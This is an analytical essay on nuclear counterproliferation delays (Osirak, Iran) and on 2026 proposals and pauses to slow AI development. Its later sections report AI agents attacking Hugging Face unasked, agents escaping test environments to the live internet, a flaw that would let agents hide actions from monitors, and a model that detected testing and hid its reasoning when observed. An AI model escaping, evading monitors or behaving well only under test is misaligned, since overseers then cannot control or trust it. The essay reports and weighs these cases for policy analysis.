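Three months after the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned in 1979, and later put him in charge. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, could then keep confirming that Osirak was in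 ruins while Iraq worked elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their factories.

Saddam had wanted a bomb before the raid. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, based on records from inside his government, reports that in the late 1970s and early 1980s he believed a bomb would cancel out Israel's nuclear threats and let him fight a long conventional war. Reiter adds that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build one. The raid therefore seems to have given an existing ambition more money and better organisation. It is hard to judge how much of this would have happened anyway, partly because the witnesses contradict each other. One former Iraqi scientist says the weapons programme began only after the raid, while Saddam's son-in-law, who ran the programme in its last years, called another scientist a "professional liar".

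A State Department assessment from August 1981 judged that Israel's raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in a bomb, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). France declined to rebuild the reactor, but Iraq still obtained centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and the technology to make them from West Germany. Inspectors were shocked by what they found after the 1991 Gulf War.

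Braut-Hegghammer warns in the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that such attacks can create a "false sense of security". Hong Kong's officials had a similar problem after two years of containing COVID-19.

### How much was luck

Iraq never got the bomb, because it invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and lost the war that followed. Inspectors then found and dismantled the secret programme under the ceasefire terms. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official whom Reiter quotes, argues that the raid delayed Saddam just long enough for this to happen.

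Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, estimates that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it hadn't invaded Kuwait. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. These dates may be too early. In August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge out of a planned 1,000, and its scientists had missed the 1990 deadline for a major breakthrough that they had promised Saddam in 1985. They had known since 1987 that they would miss it but did not tell him.

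Reiter doubts that the raid affected even the state of the programme in 1991. Iraqi scientists had not yet worked out how to build the explosive parts of a weapon or make it small enough to deliver, and they would have faced these problems with plutonium too. If he is right, Iraq would have entered the Gulf War without a bomb whether or not Israel had attacked. Pollack's argument requires that Iraq would have had a bomb by then without the raid, and that Saddam would still have invaded Kuwait at about the same time.

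The raid's planners could not have counted on that invasion, but part of the value of any delay is the chance that a war, a coup or a treaty will end the programme in the meantime. Suppose a country needs ten years to build a bomb, with a 5% chance each year that something stops the programme for good. An attack lengthens the work to 15 years, but may also make the government harder to stop.

| | Years needed | Yearly chance that the programme ends | Chance of getting the bomb |
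|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | 5% | 60% |
| Attack, resolve unchanged | 15 | 5% | 46% |
| Attack hardens resolve | 15 | 3% | 63% |
| Attack hardens resolve, longer delay | 20 | 3% | 54% |

With these invented numbers, gaining five years does considerable good if the government's determination stays the same, but does net harm if it hardens. An attack that hardened it this much would have to gain nearly seven years to do any good. The sources above disagree about whether, in Iraq's case, a slower technical route outweighed a much larger effort.

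Libya shows what a long delay can do when no attack on a reactor hardens the government's resolve. Its programme failed for three decades, mostly through incompetence. Scientists often did not come to work, and sand clogged the pipes of its research reactor. Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme in late 2003. The delay had given the government's reasons for wanting a bomb time to weaken, or at least to become less important to it than better relations with the West.

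### Iran and the agreement of 2015

Governments usually discuss Iran's programme in terms of breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it decided to. Building the bomb itself would take longer. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its programme in return for relief from sanctions. The US government estimated that the limits lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

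The agreement took effect in January 2016, and its provisions were due to end at different times.

| Provision | Due to end |
|---|---|
| At most 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium | 2026 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67%, and a stock of at most 300 kg | 2031 |
| Monitoring of the production of key centrifuge parts | 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium from mines and mills | 2041 |

President Obama acknowledged in a 2015 radio interview that, once Iran had advanced centrifuges, its breakout time could shrink almost to zero by years 13 to 15 of the agreement. The BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* explains that Israel's government considered the agreement's limits seriously flawed.

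The agreement delayed when Iran could have a large enrichment industry. It also gave other countries more time to respond if Iran broke the limits and raced for a bomb. The extra time would help only if inspectors noticed the race at its start. Iraq's deception had already taught them that visiting declared sites was not enough. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional protocol that let inspectors ask to visit places a country had not declared, and Iran agreed in 2015 to apply it. Inspection did eventually improve in the years after Osirak, but only because the Gulf War had exposed what inspectors missed.

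Some supporters hoped that Iran's politics would change before the limits ended. But the United States elected a new president, Donald Trump, who withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, after 28 months, and restored sanctions, saying he wanted a better deal. No new agreement followed. Iran kept to the main limits for about another year, then exceeded them step by step. In February 2021 it stopped applying the additional protocol, and in April it began enriching uranium to 60%. At that level about 99% of the enrichment work needed for a weapon is done.

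By June 2025 Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within a week, according to CSIS's *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran*. Because the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement, it is impossible to say whether the agreement would have led to a lasting settlement or, as its critics expected, to a much larger programme in 2031. Its withdrawal shows that a delay that depends on several governments can end when any one of them pulls out.

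Iran did not rush to build a bomb even when its breakout time was a week. CSIS judges that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had probably not decided to build one. Breakout time measures what a government could do, not whether it intends to build a bomb, so a shorter breakout time does not prove that attacking the programme would postpone one.

Fear had also led Iran to pause its programme at least once. CSIS's *Inside Trump's Strike on Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that Iran did so, and began negotiating, after the 2003 invasion of Iraq and Libya's decision to disarm. Iraq had expanded its programme after it was attacked in 1981. Iran may have reacted differently because it could respond to the threat by negotiating. Braut-Hegghammer similarly argues in her policy brief that strikes may prove counterproductive unless the attackers also address the other country's reasons for wanting a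 bomb.

### The strikes of June 2025

On June 13, 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites while the United States and Iran were still negotiating. On June 22 the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the complex at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later.

Estimates of the damage differed widely. *Did the Attacks on Iran Succeed?* (Nephew, 2025) cites a leaked preliminary US intelligence report that the strikes had added only a few months to Iran's breakout time, while Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, claimed much more. US officials later put the setback at about two years, according to the encyclopedia article *2025 United States strikes on Iranian nuclear sites*. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* explains that the size of the setback depends on whether the uranium was out of reach and whether underground facilities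 survived.

Both estimates could be roughly right, since they may measure different things. Rebuilding large enrichment plants could take years, but a country that still has uranium enriched to 60% needs only a small plant to enrich it to weapons grade. Iran had 440.9 kg of this uranium before the strikes, according to Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*. By the IAEA's usual measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

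The strikes also could not destroy what Iranian scientists knew. The Arms Control Association's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* (2025) warned that Iran could rebuild faster by using more efficient centrifuges. Estimating the setback from the time it took to build the original plants would therefore overstate it.

### What inspectors lost

On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit it on June 13, the day the bombing began. LBC's *Nuclear watchdog 'increasingly concerned' about underground Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) reports that in November 2026 inspectors still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. Iran had also not let them return to any of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025.

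In February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Israel and the US strike Iran* (2026) argued that the first strikes had already largely neutralised the nuclear programme, and that the second targeted what remained and Iran's ability to rebuild. If so, the eight months between the attacks were of little use for diplomacy or inspection, even though Iran could probably enrich much less uranium than before.

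Another opportunity came in June, when the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, as Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that month that inspections were "going to happen", according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026). Five months later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still demanding that Iran restore access and warning that nobody had verified its stockpile of enriched uranium, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

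The agreement and the strikes therefore delayed Iran's nuclear programme in different ways. Under the agreement, Iran had little enriched uranium and inspectors could measure it. Since the strikes, it has had fewer working plants, but outsiders know much less about what it is doing. A government waiting to see whether it must act again now has less information, which reduces the option value of waiting.

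Braut-Hegghammer warned in 2011 that attacking a country as advanced as Iran could speed up its pursuit of a bomb. Iran has since raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90%, but Stephen N R found no verified evidence that it had moved to build a weapon. The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring while inspectors cannot check.

Israel has said since 1981 that it will not let hostile states develop weapons of mass destruction, a policy known as the Begin doctrine after the prime minister who ordered the Osirak raid. One could defend repeated strikes under this policy as an open-ended series of short delays, each worth the time it gained. However, the target learns to hide and disperse its plants, and the attacker may lose the inspectors who could have told it where the plants were.

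### Other attacks on nuclear sites

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks did less, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. Programmes that suffered real delays were usually far from producing a bomb when they were attacked, which is also when an attacker has the least justification under international law.

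The evidence on peacetime attacks is more limited than the number 16 suggests. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012), a later summary, counts only two since 1941, the raid on Osirak and Israel's destruction of a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. Attackers also don't choose their targets at random. Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical work found that a history of violent conflict usually comes before an attack, and governments with such a history tend to have stronger reasons for wanting a bomb. Comparing attacked countries with others could therefore make attacks look less effective than they are.

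The Syrian raid is probably the strongest example of a useful delay. Syria had a single reactor, depended on foreign help, and never rebuilt. Civil war broke out four years later, and in 2014 Islamic State seized the surrounding region. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief suggests that an attack is most likely to discourage a country at this early stage, when starting again looks too expensive. As with Kuwait, though, no planner could have relied on the event that made the delay so valuable.

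Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted in 2012 that strikes on Iran would work, because its nuclear plants were spread out, some might be secret, and it had enough trained people to rebuild without much foreign help. They also thought an attack was less likely than the news suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a war. That history had changed by June 2025, since the two countries had fired on each other directly in 2024. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) examines why Iran's closeness to a bomb did not protect it. In theory, being able to build one quickly can deter an enemy, but it can also give the enemy a reason to strike first.

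### The path not taken

Case histories can show what people did with a delay. Documents and interviews can establish that Saddam expanded his programme after the Osirak raid, that he hid it, and that inspectors changed their methods once they discovered it. Case histories are much weaker evidence of how long a delay lasted, because that requires estimating when a bomb that was never built would have been finished. Estimates for the raid range from Barak's 15 years to Reiter's suggestion that it may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer.

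The evidence can improve with time. Much of what researchers now know about Iraq came from scientists' memoirs and records that became available after Saddam fell, more than twenty years after the raid. Iran's records are still closed. Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*, report that Braut-Hegghammer considered Iraq's situation unique and advised against using it to predict the effect of an attack elsewhere. Her own policy brief does draw a warning about Iran from the historical record but treats the general pattern as a hypothesis.

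Complete archives might show whether Khamenei intended to build a bomb in 2025, but they would not show what Iran's government would have decided in 2031 if the United States had stayed in the agreement.

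## Forecasts and arguments about slowing AI development

Historians may one day learn from Iran's records how its government used the time that others tried to gain. There is almost no comparable history for AI, because nobody has slowed its development for long. Arguments about slowing it therefore rest on expert judgement and a few short pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

### What the time would be for

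Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought the 2023 calls for a pause in AI development made little sense when they were made, because nobody could say how they would use the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares looking for dangerous behaviour in the weak models of those years to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation, which is called recursive self-improvement. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the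 danger if researchers spent it on alignment, which means making an AI system's aims match its developers' intentions.

According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would also use the time to tighten security and monitoring, study what happens inside models and improve tests. He suggests checkpoints instead of an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, it would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could go further.

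More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes their request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories were asking for an option, in the sense used in the earlier section on learning, because governments would gain the ability to slow development and could later decide whether to use it.

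Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* identifies three claims in the letter. They are that companies are close to automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that the ability to slow down is a good response. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find evidence for the first claim but are less sure how much danger would follow, or whether slowing down would do more good than harm. They recommend preparations that would be cheap or useful even if the danger proved small, such as technology that lets rival governments check each other's compliance with an agreement.

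Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wants AI development to slow down now. In an interview with Reed (2026), he describes a pause of a few months just before a company trains a very dangerous model. During the pause, developers could move people to safety work and would have time to use safer methods that run two to ten times slower. He would also like a treaty for a longer slowdown, and thinks agreement among fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be enough to begin one.

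### How much time

Others want a delay of far more than a year or two. Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that making the risk very small would take many years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, propose a global ban with no end date. Even this ban may only be a postponement, since Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after genetic engineering has produced a team of people brilliant enough to manage it.

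Much of this disagreement is about how fast the risk falls while people wait. The table starts from a 75% risk if AI development continues at full speed, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project's example and also used in Gan's scenario.

| Yearly fall in risk | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 68% | 45% |
| 25% | 56% | 42% | 4% |
| 50% | 38% | 19% | Under 0.1% |

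In the middle row, Amodei and Lifland could both be right. A two-year delay greatly reduces the danger, by almost half, but leaves a risk that few people would call small. The top row suits someone who thinks researchers don't yet know how to solve the problem. In that case, a two-year delay achieves little, and even a ten-year delay leaves a very high risk.

The AI Futures Project supposes that careful pacing could lower the risk from 75% to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. The risk would have to fall by 47% if this took one extra year, or by 27% a year if it took two. The project's forecasters chose the 75% and 40% figures for illustration and say they are highly uncertain about how hard alignment is.

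The rules Amodei has proposed would delay advanced AI by much less than a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlines a law for frontier AI that includes a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. Lifland estimates that a 60–90 day wait would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if kept in place throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

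Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates from his forecasting model that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, so the later run can start with better methods. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to each new model and interrupts the feedback from one generation to the next.

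Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day waiting period absurdly short. Even if six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic, the waits would total 84 days. He compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop rather than slow slightly. The comparison fits someone who expects to learn nothing on the way, but slowing down makes a driver safer if they can see far enough ahead to brake. Amodei's case depends on better tests and monitoring providing that visibility.

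Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training or use of a model whose safeguards are inadequate for its capabilities. This power could cause a much longer delay than a fixed wait, or no delay, depending on how officials judge the evidence.

### Overhang

The first section mentioned the worry that an overhang of unused computing power could build up during a pause. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that an earlier overhang, of chips and data, contributed to the present surge in AI. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and the internet held vast amounts of text. Companies could redirect both to AI, and the world's supply of AI computing power has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

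A pause could let the resources for AI development build up. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, described how this might happen during a lull in progress, since computing keeps getting cheaper and the supplies of energy and trained people keep growing for reasons unrelated to the latest models.

Suppose each generation of models needs four times as much computing power as the last. If companies' computing power doubles every six months, they can build one new generation a year. Now suppose governments forbid training larger models for a time, but companies keep adding chips.

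| Length of pause | Computing power grows | Generations' worth built up | If chip limits slow doubling to every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 times | 1 | A quarter |
| 2 years | 16 times | 2 | Half |
| 3 years | 64 times | 3 | Three-quarters |

After a three-year pause without chip limits, a company could immediately train a model three generations ahead. It would have built that model at about the same date without the pause. The pause would have delayed only the weaker models, from which people could have learned how the stronger ones might go wrong.

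Real companies would probably catch up more slowly. Researchers learn from each generation how to build the next, and a training run that skips two generations might fail. The chips would also be busy serving customers of existing models. But a company can quickly switch chips from serving customers to training, so this reduces the overhang only if something prevents the switch. One of the AI Futures Project's options would require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. This would keep up their income, and therefore their incentive to buy more chips.

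The obvious reply is to limit chips as well, and Yudkowsky and Soares's ban would cover both computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. The last column of the table shows how much a limit on chips could achieve by itself. Algorithms are harder to restrict, because a few researchers with an idea are easier to hide than a large data centre. If algorithms kept improving, a fixed amount of computing power would go further each year, and the limit would have to keep tightening. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, at which point nobody could control them.

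He also worries that the system for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. Governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian, but inspecting algorithm research would mean monitoring ordinary intellectual work. A government could lift a pause in steps, allowing one larger generation of models at a time. This would restore the chance to learn from intermediate models, provided the government kept its authority after the pause became unpopular.

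Irving uses the similar phrase "product overhang" for something different, the unused potential of existing models. He told Reed that even if all new training stopped for ten years, people would still be finding better ways to use the models of June 2026. He concedes that stronger models would do more. If he is right about existing models, a pause would give up less medical and economic progress than the timing models in an earlier section assume.

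### Work that moves elsewhere

A pause might stop careful developers while others continue. Bostrom mentions that work could move underground or to less cooperative states, and that a national security exemption could shift it from companies to the military, which would be less open and might do less competent safety research. An international agreement could tempt some governments to cheat secretly, or lead to conflict over accusations of cheating.

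Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely, for instance by training on the outputs of American models.

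China would therefore probably slow down somewhat if the United States did. If US companies withheld each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait six more months to learn from it. The article concludes that limits on American companies' computing power would shrink the US lead but would be unlikely to eliminate it. This conclusion is weaker if spies can steal finished but unreleased models.

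On these estimates, the United States could probably slow down alone for some months, and perhaps about a year, before losing its lead. That barely reaches the low end of what Amodei hoped for and is much less than Lifland wants. Lifland would pause now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

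The political condition may be harder to meet than the technical one. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that fear of China leads people to overreact to selective signs that it is catching up. If so, a larger lead would not necessarily make a slowdown more acceptable.

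Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's first essay. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". In September the two countries did set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but doesn't commit either to slowing down.

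### Spending the willingness to pause

If governments paused too early and nothing visible came of it, people might refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. Bostrom puts this first in his list of 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a campaign fails to win a pause and no catastrophe follows, people may also stop listening to those who gave the warnings. Leicht called this a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect.

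Several of Bostrom's other cases concern politics. Governments might write rules that produce paperwork without reducing the danger. Campaigners might turn to violence, or the industry might unite against its critics and push out its safety researchers. A recession might make people see the world as a competition for limited resources. A short moratorium might become a permanent ban. He also lists possible benefits, such as more money for safety research as a milder alternative to pausing.

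The list doesn't include the likelihood of each outcome, and some of the outcomes are incompatible, since a pause that people abandon as pointless after six months cannot also become permanent. Several depend on how the pause is designed. A pause tied to a test result, with a date for review, is less likely to drag on or look arbitrary than one that begins because a campaign has succeeded.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 give a little evidence that a developer can remain willing to pause again after a first pause. The company restarted its largest training run on August 28, after a pause of a few weeks, and paused again on September 20. But both pauses were short and followed alarming discoveries about its own models, so they are weak evidence about whether a whole country would accept a second pause after a first that had lasted two years.

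### The pauses of 2026

| Company | What it held back | When | What it reported doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its largest training run | A few weeks, until August 28 | Tighter security and more tests |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | Repaired flaws that let AI agents escape |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | From November to January or later | Fixed more than 18,000 security issues |
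| Anthropic | Use of new frontier models to improve later ones | The first 14 days after training | Began as an experiment |

OpenAI's second pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that agents escaped to the live internet through previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and tightened its network. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

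Outsiders could check one of these findings. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents discovered that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Its developers had corrected the underlying error in February without knowing that it was dangerous, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them.

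OpenAI's own defences are harder to judge. On October 22 the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research published findings from a review earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

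Anthropic's postponement did not follow an incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei said the company had used the time to move people to security and monitoring, and would extend the delay if it was still dissatisfied in January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic had told investors in an October filing, before its shares began trading, that it had postponed a model by more than a month. The article concedes that false statements in such a filing carry legal risk, so some delay probably did happen.

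The objection may weaken. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and evaluators with employee-level access could see when training starts. The 14-day rule is harder to police because safety research is exempt and Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research.

### What weeks can achieve

The pauses produced measurable repairs, but OpenAI may not have needed to stop training to find the flaws, since its agents could have attacked the test environments while other work continued. Stopping did keep its most capable models out of those environments until the company had fixed the flaws. Anthropic's 18,000 issues are hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were. Most might have been trivial, as the mixed results of Project Glasswing suggest, or a few might have allowed someone to steal a model.

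A delay of weeks did much less to show whether a model was safe. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes the tests of GPT-6 Astra that followed OpenAI's first pause. About half the time, the model could tell that researchers were testing it, so it may have behaved well only because of the test. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down far less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

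How long to wait depends on where the risk comes from. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to believe that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. If carelessness is the main problem, a few weeks of network repairs are valuable and a year or two might be plenty. If nobody yet knows how to align AI that is more capable than its supervisors, those repairs do little to help, and the useful work may need many steps that have to be done one after another.

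Irving suspects the second. He told Reed about Sparrow, a Google DeepMind model that he and his colleagues had trained to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they later trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but also wrote racist poems. He expects a similar failure when AI surpasses human ability, where none of today's evidence applies. If he is right, studying current models for longer could give researchers false confidence, and they would need theory as well as experiments. His organisation is working on mathematical models of supervision, and he thinks even a proof that some method fails would be useful, because companies could abandon that method.

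Like Bostrom, the AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable late in the process. A constant limit on computing power mostly adds time earlier, when models are weaker, so the forecasters would prefer a limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would hold it below a ceiling. The forecasters accept that companies would press the assessors for lower estimates and that a hostile government could abuse the system. They see one advantage in gaining time early, which is that companies with poor security have less worth stealing while their models are weaker.

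How much safer a month makes AI also depends on how fast AI is improving. METR found in November that help from AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times. If safety research had sped up equally, each new level of capability would arrive after as much safety work as before, but if it had not sped up at all, each would arrive after about half as much. The number of repaired flaws isn't enough to determine which case is closer to the truth.

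It would be more useful to ask the same experts how likely a catastrophe is if dangerous AI arrives in 2028, 2030 or 2040, and what work they assume people will do in between. The AI Futures Project's 75% and 40% have roughly this form, but they are examples in a policy proposal. To test them, a reader would most need to know how much extra time there would be and what research people would do in it.
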